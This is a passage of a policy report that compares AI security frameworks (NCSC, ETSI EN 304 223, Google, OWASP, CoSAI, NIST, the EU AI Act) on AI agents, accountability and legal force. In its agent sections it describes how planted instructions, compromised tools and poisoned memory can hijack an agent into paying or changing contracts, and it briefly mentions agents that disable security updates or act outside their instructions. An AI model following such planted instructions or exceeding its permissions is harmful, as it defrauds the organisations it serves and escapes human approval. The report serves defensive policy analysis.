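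Still, customers would very likely complain to the retailer first, since they may not know the other companies exist. The retailer would then have to recover what it could from its suppliers. It has little chance of changing a large model company's standard terms, which it may have accepted by clicking "I agree", but a better chance of negotiating with the software firm, which all four frameworks make responsible for limiting the chatbot's access to data. Their contract could state which records the chatbot may read, require a test of that limit before launch, name who can shut the chatbot down at night, and say who pays if the limit fails.

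## How do the frameworks deal with AI agents?

The Joint Guidelines and EN 304 223 each contain little more than a sentence about AI systems that act on other systems. Google, OWASP, CoSAI and several governments have published guidance specifically for agents since May 2025. Google and the governments agree that an agent needs its own identity, narrow permissions and a person in charge of it, but they disagree about what work to give it. Six national agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, while Google explains how to build one that handles customers' returns.

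### What changes when a model can act

A chatbot that follows a planted instruction may give a false answer or reveal data it can read, but an agent can also send an email, delete a file or buy something. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) point out in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that the possible harm grows with what the agent is authorized to do.

Agents also give attackers more chances. An agent typically makes a plan, uses a tool, reads the result and revises the plan, and it may do this many times in one task. An attacker could plant instructions in any of those results. If each web page an agent reads has an independent 1% chance of hijacking it, an agent that reads 50 pages has about a 40% chance of following an attacker's instructions at least once.

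*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, describes how an attacker could exploit an agent's permissions. In its example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and checks its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. Through the agent, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", because a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The agent's actions look legitimate in the company's records, so the fraud takes longer to discover.

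Identity also matters because agents log in to other systems with secret keys or tokens. If five agents share a key, a thief who steals it can pose as any of them, and the company can't cancel the key without locking out all five.

Many agents store facts and preferences for later, which can make an attack last. Díaz and colleagues warn that an agent could summarise a malicious document, save the planted instruction as a fact and act on it in unrelated work. The purchasing agent might, for example, record from one invoice that a certain supplier's bills need no approval, and that record would remain even if the invoice were deleted.

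Agents often choose their own tools, partly by reading their descriptions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers can publish malicious tools under names close to those of legitimate ones. A tool can also send text back to the model, so a malicious one can insert further instructions.

An AI agent can cause harm without being attacked. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require restarts. An agent told to "email Mike" might choose the wrong Mike and send him confidential plans. These are failures of safety rather than security by Lin, Sun and Shroff's definitions, but Google and the six agencies cover them alongside attacks. This is sensible because the agent's permissions limit the damage in both cases.

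### What the earlier documents offer

In the Joint Guidelines, NCSC and CISA tell developers that if an AI component can trigger actions, they should apply "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions". EN 304 223 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that an AI system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality" and to assess the risks of those permissions.

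Either rule would have reduced the damage in the purchasing example, but ETSI's test is easy to pass. A purchasing agent has to pay suppliers, so its power to pay is "required for functionality" whether it can spend £100 or £100,000 without approval. The organisation might catch an excessive limit in its risk assessment, but ETSI lets it decide how much risk is acceptable. The provision also doesn't cover what an agent remembers, how it proves its identity, or whether it may pass its permissions to another agent.

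Much of this is due to when the frameworks were written. NCSC and CISA wrote their guidance in 2023, when most companies were using language models to produce text. EN 304 223 is newer but kept most of the UK Code's wording. OWASP was quicker to address agents. Its list for language-model applications already had an entry on "excessive agency", and it published a separate list for agents the day after ETSI adopted EN 304 223.

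### Google's principles, OWASP's list and CoSAI's papers

Díaz and colleagues set out three principles in May 2025: agents must have well-defined human controllers, their powers must have limits, and people must be able to observe their actions and planning.

Under the first principle, the system must reliably tell its controllers' instructions apart from any other text it reads. It should also ask for explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as authorising a large payment or deleting a lot of data. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that current language models can't reliably separate instructions from other text, so they want developers to combine the model's judgement with fixed rules in ordinary software. The confirmation step is easier to build, because ordinary software can hold a payment until a person approves it.

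The second principle goes further than ETSI's provision because its limits change with the task. An agent may need to delete files when it tidies folders, but it should lose that power while it helps someone write a story. Agents must not be able to raise their own privileges, and users must be able to inspect and withdraw any authority they have given.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) states in a heading that agents' powers must have limitations. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog praises the paper's clear diagrams but mocks this statement as obvious. That criticism of the heading is fair, since hardly anyone argues for unlimited powers. Matching permissions to each task is a more substantial idea, but something has to work out what the task is. If the model does this itself, a planted instruction that changes how the model interprets its task could also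 get it more permissions. The published abstract calls the framework "aspirational", so the paper is not evidence that Google's own agents already meet it.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out on 9 December 2025, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security company Cycode. The list draws on real incidents, including the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft Copilot. The first entry is "agent goal hijack", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as an attacker using malicious content to change the agent's goal. Other entries include tool misuse and poisoned memory.

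OWASP's main recommendation is "least agency", which Aikido, another security company, summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This differs from least privilege. A purchasing agent that can pay only approved suppliers has limited privileges, but it still has a lot of agency if it decides alone when to pay them and how much. The company could reduce that agency by having the agent prepare payments and an employee send them.

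CoSAI has concentrated on how agents connect to other systems. It published a paper in January 2026 on securing MCP, the protocol that links models to outside tools, and another in April on agents' identity and access. The two subjects are closely related because each tool an agent reaches through MCP must check which agent is making the request and on whose authority. CoSAI already plans a second version of the MCP guidance, which suggests that advice on this subject goes out of date quickly.

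### The government guidance

CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption* on 1 May 2026. Its six issuers are the Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and the NSA from the United States, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. (The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is a web edition of the same guidance from 21 July, so some readers may come across the later date.)

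The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort the risks into five types: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the way connected agents and tools affect one another, and unclear accountability. Their recommendations on permissions and approval are much more specific than those in the Joint Guidelines:

- Ask first whether the task needs an agent. Abolishing a pointless process may be safer than automating it.
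- Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of approved agents, and refuse access to any agent that isn't on it.
- Check permissions at every request. An agent that passed a check when it started may no longer be entitled to the same access.
- Use credentials that expire when the job ends, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless.
- Stop agents from changing their own privileges or passing them on without approval and an expiry time.
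- Have the system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and never leave that decision to the agent.

The last recommendation matters most for prompt injection. If an agent can decide for itself whether a payment needs approval, an attacker may be able to avoid the approval step by telling the agent that the payment is routine.

Singapore has taken a more incremental approach. CSA Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), dated 17 June, presents an addendum for public consultation. The addendum adds measures for agents to the country's 2024 guidelines and companion guide, so system owners can keep the general measures they already use and add the new ones.

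The NCSC published further advice of its own on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it.

The NCSC's first recommendation is to decide how much autonomy an agent needs. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* lists the guidance's three degrees of human involvement: people approve actions beforehand, people watch and can step in, or the agent works without human review. The right choice depends on what could happen if the agent behaved unexpectedly.

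The NCSC also wants organisations to write down what the agent is for, which "red lines" it must not cross, and when it should stop and ask. On long jobs, an agent may compress its earlier context to save space and lose an important restriction, so operators may need to repeat it. This is useful advice that older frameworks had little reason to include. But the NCSC warns organisations not to rely on prompts alone, and the model may still not follow a repeated instruction.

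NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, issued jointly with the NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their instructions during training and evaluation.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility for an agent's errors and to define legal accountability in their policies, but don't say who should be responsible. They explain that this is difficult to decide because, if one agent plans a payment, a second looks up the details and a third sends the money, it may be hard to tell which agent or design decision caused a mistake. Recording each transfer of authority between agents, as they advise, would at least let the company trace who gave the third agent the power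 to pay.

Díaz and colleagues at Google want every agent to have one or more controlling users, identifiable people whose instructions it follows. This works well for a personal assistant but less well for an airline's booking agent, because the passenger gives the instructions while the airline chooses the permissions. If the agent cancels the wrong flight, the passenger had only very limited control over it.

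The NCSC's August advice is the most concrete. Turner reports that, for higher-risk uses, it recommends making named individuals or groups responsible for what an agent does. It also encourages organisations to make their agents easy for outsiders to identify, for example by adding contact details to outgoing messages. A supplier that receives an unusual order from an agent could then find out whom to contact.

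Under the May guidance, a human remains accountable for an agent's actions and their consequences, according to *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. In court, liability will often fall on the organisation rather than the employee. Air Canada was held liable for what its chatbot told a passenger, and a company would probably also be liable for the actions of its AI purchasing agent.

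The named owner of an AI agent can't necessarily check everything it does. If one employee is responsible for 30 agents that each take 200 actions a day, spending ten seconds on each of the 6,000 actions would take nearly 17 hours. The owner's main job is therefore to decide what the agents may do and which few actions need a person's approval. The owner needs the authority to refuse a permission, because otherwise they could be blamed for actions they had no power to prevent.

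In CoSAI's shared responsibility framework, Stout and colleagues make the agent platform and the application developer jointly accountable for the most autonomous agents. This puts more of the burden on suppliers, whereas the NCSC and Google look mainly to the people who run or use the agent. There is a case for both approaches, since the user decides what the agent is for and the supplier knows more about how it fails. But a company that assumes its supplier is accountable may never appoint an owner, and the supplier may not accept the role either. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire about agents' identity, records and user control, disclaims liability for any loss that results from using it.

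### Low-risk tasks only, or wide use?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners contradict themselves on whether organisations should use AI agents for anything beyond low-risk tasks. They write in their introduction that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but in their conclusion they advise "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier tasks can follow.

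The rest of their guidance fits the conclusion better than the introduction. They recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages. They also recommend that several agents and a human approve "high stakes actions", although an organisation that followed the introduction would never let an agent attempt such actions. They acknowledge that agents already support critical work in defence and infrastructure.

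The NCSC has also encouraged both caution and adoption. In its May summary, reposted by New Business, it tells organisations to use agents "only for low-risk tasks". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* shows that the same summary ends by encouraging "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption". The August advice is mainly for organisations whose agents will have significant autonomy, and covers agents that work in live systems with little or no human intervention. In its blog post *One does not simply defend agentically*, the NCSC also encourages defenders to make more use of agents, although defending a network is hard to describe as a non-sensitive task.

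An agency can reasonably advise against something and still help people who do it anyway. But a manager who read only the May introduction would reject projects that the August advice explains how to run.

Google assumes that companies will use agents widely. Díaz and colleagues expect "fleets" of them, and accept that greater autonomy makes an agent both more useful and riskier. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a customer support agent that Google built as an open-source example. It reads customers' return requests and works with sensitive systems. Google put safeguards outside the model in case an attacker took control of the agent.

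Whether an agent that pays refunds counts as "low-risk" depends on whether the company measures the risk of one action or of many. One wrong refund of £40 hardly matters, but if someone tricks the agent into paying 1,000 of them overnight, the company loses £40,000. The six agencies suggest classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. That is a good start, but a company should also work out the most damage an agent could do by repeating a small action.

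Each side's position suits its interests. Google sells models and tools for building agents, so it gains when agents are widely used. Security agencies gain little when agents make a company more productive and may be criticized after a serious breach, which could make them too cautious.

The evidence currently favours caution, because prompt injection still has no reliable defence and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners consider current tests too immature to validate an agent's security reliably. But Google and the six agencies differ less in practice than the introduction to *Careful adoption* suggests, since both want a person to approve serious actions that are hard to undo. Under either set of advice, a company could let an agent draft payments for large orders, as long as an employee sends them and the task doesn't expose sensitive data.

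They also differ over the use of several agents. Google Cloud advises companies to divide a job among several agents if it becomes too complex for a human to oversee. The six agencies warn that one compromised agent can mislead the others and that errors can spread between them. Dividing the job makes each part easier to understand, but it may leave nobody who understands the whole. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because the six agencies also recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict limits on what passes between them.

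Their own advice on approval has a related weakness. They suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. If all those agents run on the same model, text that fools one will probably fool the rest, so requiring three approvals may be little safer than requiring one.

Finally, the frameworks disagree about whether agents need a new discipline. Díaz and colleagues call agent security a specialised field, and CoSAI argues that agents bring problems that traditional frameworks "were never designed to handle". The six agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, but concede that rules designed for people don't always work for agents. For most companies the agencies' approach is probably better, because the staff who already manage logins and permissions are the ones who can limit an agent's access. A separate AI team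 might understand the model but not know which old account gives it access to payroll.

The NCSC and its partners could settle the main question in the formal guidance they are now writing. They would need to state whether "low-risk" is a lasting limit or only the first stage, and list the actions that always require a person's approval.

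## What can make a voluntary framework binding?

A voluntary AI security framework gains force when lawmakers write it into law, customers write it into contracts, or regulators and judges use it to decide what counts as reasonable security. None of the main frameworks has gained much force in any of these ways. The EU is preparing a different standard for its AI Act instead of adopting EN 304 223, and the US defence department doesn't appear to have issued the AI security framework that Congress ordered in December 2025. For now, most companies face more legal pressure from older laws on personal data and consumer protection.

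### No penalty and no supervisor

NIST states that its guidance has no force of law, and NCSC and CISA offer theirs "as is". ETSI intends EN 304 223 only for professionals experienced enough to interpret it, and rules out liability for lost profits and other indirect losses. A company that followed the standard and still lost customers after a break-in would be unlikely to recover the lost profits from ETSI.

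No framework has a supervisor or a penalty. Nobody inspects companies to see whether they follow the Joint Guidelines. A Developer that skips a "shall" in EN 304 223 cannot be fined and only loses the right to say that it conforms.

Existing law covers false claims of conformity. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, so a company risks FTC action if it advertises that it follows the UK Code but keeps no inventory of its models. A company can avoid this risk by not claiming to follow the Code.

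| Framework | Legal status | Most likely route to legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Guidelines; NSA-led guides; *Careful adoption* | Government advice | Evidence of good practice in a legal case |
| UK Code | Voluntary government code | A statute, as happened to part of an earlier UK code |
| EN 304 223 | European and national standard, linked to no law | Contracts |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Statutes that reward its use, as in Texas |
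| SP 800-218A | Voluntary | Federal purchasing |
| NIST's attack report | Reference work | None of its own; it supplies terms for other documents |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Draft, voluntary | Evidence of good practice, once final |
| NIST's control overlays | Not final | Federal agencies must already use the catalogue they adapt |
| Guidance from Singapore, France, Germany and ENISA | Government advice | National regulators and public buyers |
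| TC260's framework | Guidance | Separate Chinese rules for public generative AI services |
| SAIF; OWASP's lists; CoSAI's papers | Private guidance | Contracts |
| AI Controls Matrix | Private catalogue | Customers that demand a listing or certificate |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco frameworks | Company policy or customer advice | The company's own contracts |

### European standards and the AI Act

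National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard EN 304 223, which took effect in Estonia on 31 December 2025. Adoption gives the standard a national reference number, but companies can still choose not to follow it. ETSI lists the AI Act only as an informative reference, so a company can conform to the standard without using the Act.

A harmonised standard has a much stronger legal effect. It comes about in four steps:

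1. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard to support a particular law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the result as a translation of legal requirements into technical specifications.
2. A committee writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. The organisation publishes the standard, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
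4. Authorities then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers.

The EU took this method from its product safety rules, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. Even a harmonised standard is voluntary in a narrow sense, because a company can comply with the law in another way. But it must then show for itself that its security is good enough, so most companies will probably prefer the presumption.

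EN 304 223 missed the first step because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the AI Act's standards on high-risk systems. ETSI does write standards to support other EU laws, and in August 2026 it proposed 17 for the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The article's summary says vendors "will have to meet" these standards, which overstates their force. The first standard supporting that Act came out on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). An AI product can fall under both Acts, so these standards may affect some AI companies sooner than anything written for AI.

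Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and scoring credit. The draft standard for this article is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), known as prEN 18282. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

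The draft looks more useful to an auditor than EN 304 223. It is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and has sections on what counts as passing a test and how much the simulated attacker should know. But if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can still use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and gives about one page out of more than 50 to threats against generative AI, which is presumably where prompt injection belongs.

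Most customer-service chatbots aren't high-risk under the Act, so even a finished standard would put little pressure on the furniture retailer to comply with it. CEN-CENELEC note that the standard can also apply to other systems, but for those it would be as voluntary as EN 304 223.

The standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's research page *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. An amendment to the Act in 2026 then postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

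By October 2026 only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had been published. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, lists the cybersecurity standard as under development. Germany's public consultation on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC plan to publish the final text on 12 January 2027. That would leave companies less than 11 months before the first high-risk rules apply, and the Commission would still have to cite the standard before anyone gained the presumption. If the standard comes too late, the law will apply anyway. Companies might then use EN 304 223 to help show that they took security seriously, but they would not gain the presumption.

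CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the work, which allow some standards to skip the final formal vote. But a document that can be used to judge whether a company has obeyed the law deserves close public scrutiny. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November to make the process more open. Readers also have to pay for the full draft, which DIN sells from €149.80, while ETSI provides EN 304 223 for free.

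### Statutes that use voluntary documents

The best precedent for the UK Code is the British government's 2018 code for smart home devices. It had 13 guidelines and, like the AI code, became the basis for an ETSI standard. Parliament then passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, which allowed ministers to make part of it compulsory. Since April 2024, makers of these devices have had to avoid universal default passwords, publish a way to report flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

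The UK took five and a half years to make three of the 13 guidelines binding. All three are easy to check. For example, an inspector can look for a default password in minutes. If the UK did the same with the AI code, the most likely candidates would be the duties to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and cryptographic hashes. A duty to make a "thorough" assessment would be much harder to enforce.

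California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires some AI developers to publish a framework and then follow it. The law applies mainly to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each framework must explain, among other things, how the developer takes account of national and international standards and how it protects unreleased model weights.

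SB 53 therefore makes a company's own promises binding, without requiring it to adopt EN 304 223 or NIST's guidance. Legislators don't have to write one rule for every laboratory, and competitors and journalists can read what each has promised. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a breach is much harder to prove when a laboratory has committed only to "industry-leading security" than when it has listed 20 specific measures. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer group.

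Texas instead rewards companies for following a voluntary framework. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a legal defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. But security is only one part of the NIST profile, and the Texas law is mostly about harmful uses of AI, so the defence won't do much to protect model weights.

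The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but it describes a way to meet a binding duty under the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to secure them adequately. Signatories must, for instance, say which kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused. Meta still has the same legal duty and has to show in some other way that it complies.

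The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament points out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. A signatory could therefore follow the code and still have to argue that it complied with the law.

Officials and lawyers treat the EU's GPAI Code of Practice much like legislation, even though it is voluntary. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a single commitment by its literal meaning, context and purpose, as a lawyer would interpret a statute. The commitment requires a company to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The company must describe this arrangement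 in its safety and security framework. EN 304 223 has nothing this specific about a company's internal structure. A laboratory with hundreds of security staff probably needs such detail more than a small Developer does.

### Government purchasing

A government can impose security terms on its suppliers without regulating everyone else. The UK has done this since 2014 with Cyber Essentials, a basic cybersecurity certificate that it requires for some central government contracts. It doesn't appear to have done the same with the AI code.

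The most ambitious attempt to make an AI security framework binding is Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the defence secretary to develop a security framework for AI that the department buys. The framework must deal with insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and it covers source code, training data and model weights. The department must then change its purchasing rules to require contractors that develop, deploy, store or host this AI to follow the framework.

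Unlike ETSI, Congress specified what the protection should be proportionate to: the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone steals or tampers with the AI. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers that handle intelligence and military secrets. Congress's approach is closer to RAND's than to ETSI's, because a contractor couldn't choose weak security simply by accepting the risk.

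But Section 1513 also requires the department to weigh better security against any slowdown in AI development, and sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the department only had to send Congress a status update by 16 June 2026. The law firm thinks the rules could become a general industry standard because the department buys so much. That is plausible for companies that sell the same model to the military and to banks, though a supplier could instead build a separate, better-protected version for the military.

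Progress has been poor. Congress told the department to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defence contractors protect sensitive information. CMMC began with the defence act for 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the second phase, which was due in November and would have required many contractors to get certificates from outside assessors. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department, now called the Department of War, blames "prohibitive compliance costs" that it says were driving innovative companies away. Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reports that officials were still working through contractors' comments in September.

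A neighbouring provision, Section 1512, required a review of the department's own AI security by 31 August, covering any gaps and how well its practices match industry frameworks (Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* discusses the deadline). *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, counts Section 1513 as a success, but a year after the act became law, the section has had little effect in practice.

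Contractors still have to assess themselves against NIST's standard for protecting sensitive information. In 2025 Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000, without admitting liability, to settle claims that included giving the department a false cybersecurity score. Self-assessment is therefore somewhat binding when the customer is the US government, which can sue over false claims for payment. A private company that buys a chatbot because of a vendor's self-assessment would usually have to rely on its contract if the assessment was false.

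Civilian purchasing has moved faster. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, issued a contract clause for AI that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the GSA issued it as a policy change, ahead of formal rulemaking. Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors and tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's guardrails. The government can suspend use of the model at any time.

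The clause shows how quickly a buyer can create binding terms, but it doesn't appear to require any of the main security frameworks. Many of its terms concern accuracy, bias and the handling of data. GSA dropped a plan to apply the clause to subcontractors according to their role, and now applies it only to those that handle government data. The chip company Nvidia had argued that obligations should "follow the data". That approach works well against leaks but badly against backdoors, because the company that trained the model may never touch the government's data.

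NIST's control overlays could become binding more easily than most other frameworks. US law already requires federal agencies to select controls from the NIST catalogue that the overlays adapt, so an agency could apply a finished overlay without a new statute. Purchasing rules can also make a framework binding, but they can be withdrawn. In 2022 the White House told agencies to buy software only from producers that attested to following secure development practices drawn from the NIST framework that SP 800-218A extends. In January 2026 it withdrew that rule and left the decision to each agency.

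A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would impose security reporting requirements on companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The companies would have to report their security measures and who can access their model weights, and confirm every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 72 hours and any serious vulnerability within seven days.

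Even this bill would make only the reporting compulsory and leave the security guidance voluntary. The Pentagon would learn that a laboratory let 900 people copy its weights, but the bill wouldn't directly stop the laboratory from doing so. The department could threaten to switch suppliers, but that threat is serious only if another supplier has an equally good model. The bill was still a proposal in October. If Congress adopts such measures, it would probably do so through the annual defence act, which LawAI, a legal research institute, describes as one of Congress's most powerful tools for AI policy. Drafts of the 2027 act also deal with buying AI.

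### "Reasonable" security

Many laws require reasonable or appropriate security without listing the measures. Under European and British data protection law, for example, what is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost and the risk. A regulator or judge then has to decide what a competent company would have done, and published guidance is an obvious place to look.

Non-binding guidance helped defeat a company's legal argument in an ordinary cybersecurity case. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC sued the company for unfair business practices. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a US appeals court rejected that argument, partly because a 2007 FTC guidebook had advised against many of the practices in question, even though it hadn't made any particular measure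 a legal requirement.

The UK's data protection regulator did something similar when it fined the law firm Tuckers £98,000 in 2022 after a ransomware attack. The regulator considered guidance from the NCSC and the criteria for Cyber Essentials, which the firm had failed to meet ten months before the attack. Failing Cyber Essentials wasn't itself a breach of the law, but it helped show that the firm's security was inadequate.

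*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) shows the limits of this approach. Another US appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. Provisions in EN 304 223 that use words like "thorough" or "proportionate" have the same weakness. A judge might use such a provision as background but would find it hard to order a company to comply with it.

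No court or regulator appears to have used an AI security framework as its benchmark yet. The furniture retailer's leak would make a good test case. Its chatbot could read every customer's record, and the Joint Guidelines, EN 304 223, SAIF and CoSAI all call for narrower access. The retailer would struggle to argue that limiting the chatbot's database access was an obscure or unreasonable precaution. It would have a better defence if someone criticised it only for failing to block the injected instruction, because nobody knows how to do that reliably.

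Ignoring well-known guidance may count against a company, but following it won't necessarily protect the company, as NIST warns about its own guidance. In 2018, Ohio reduced this imbalance for ordinary cybersecurity by giving businesses a defence against certain data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Ohio's list has no framework written specifically for AI security. Adding one would give companies a concrete reason to adopt it, but if the framework were too vague, the defence would also protect companies with weak security.

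### Contracts and insurance

Private companies can make a standard almost unavoidable even when no law requires it. Banks that process card payments require shops, by contract, to follow PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. A shop that refuses may be unable to take cards. This works because a few card networks control access to card payments, which nearly every shop needs.

AI security has no equivalent yet. Model developers and cloud firms have the most control over AI supply, and their standard terms mostly put duties on customers. Large buyers such as banks and hospitals could shift duties onto suppliers by demanding conformity with EN 304 223. A contract that only requires the supplier to follow EN 304 223 would leave all of the standard's "should" provisions optional, so a careful buyer would also make some of them contractual duties, starting with independent testing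 and the sharing of test results.

A small buyer could instead ask for a certificate from a scheme such as ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1. The buyer would still need to know what the assessor checked, and it may have no practical alternative if the only suitable supplier refuses to provide a certificate.

Insurers can influence security through their questions, prices and exclusions. A company's answers to those questions can matter as much as any security standard. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer, International Control Services, had wrongly stated that it used multifactor login throughout its systems. The customer, which had already suffered a ransomware attack, agreed to the cancellation and so lost its cover. An insurer that asked about a chatbot's database permissions could make companies take an otherwise voluntary measure very seriously.

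Some insurers are trying to build on AI standards. The company behind AIUC-1, for example, combines certification with insurance for AI agents. Others may prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard policy wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general business liability cover.

Insurers have reason to be cautious because AI failures can be closely linked. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a costly attack. If the attacks are independent, the insurer can price for about ten claims a year. If the companies all use the same model and share one flaw, it might have 99 years without a claim and then 1,000 claims at once. The yearly average is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer. Certifying each customer's own security would do little to reduce the danger from the shared model.

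### Should the frameworks stay voluntary?

One argument for voluntary frameworks is speed. The NCSC issued interim advice on agents in August 2026, soon after several incidents, and can replace it when it knows more. The AI Act's cybersecurity standard is due more than three and a half years after the Commission requested it. Voluntary advice also makes international agreement easier. Agencies from 18 countries could endorse the Joint Guidelines in 2023 because none of those countries had to change its laws.

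The US administration's arguments are mostly about cost. According to the Washington Examiner, an executive order of June 2026 promotes AI for cyber defence and rejects a licensing regime for AI development. The Pentagon suspended outside certification, citing cost. Cost is a reasonable concern for small firms, but a much less convincing one for the companies that train the largest models. Some of those companies have Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

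Raposo (2026) makes a related complaint about the EU in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She believes the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement delayed these demands without fixing them. Her argument is a reason for caution about making a framework binding quickly, since a later start date doesn't fix badly designed requirements.

The main argument against relying on voluntary frameworks is that other people often bear the cost of bad security. Suppose a software firm could spend £50,000 a year on better access controls and outside testing to prevent a leak that otherwise has a 2% chance of happening each year. The leak would cost the firm £500,000 and its customers £5 million. On average, the controls would save the firm £10,000 a year, much less than they cost, but they would save the firm and its customers £110,000 in total. The firm would break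 even only if it had to cover at least £2 million of its customers' losses, and suppliers' contracts often limit their liability to far less.

RAND and Nevo make a similar argument about model weights. Some legislators from both US parties agree that voluntary action is insufficient. Banks worries about foreign theft of American technology, and Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House group called for AI security legislation in September 2026, after autonomous agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

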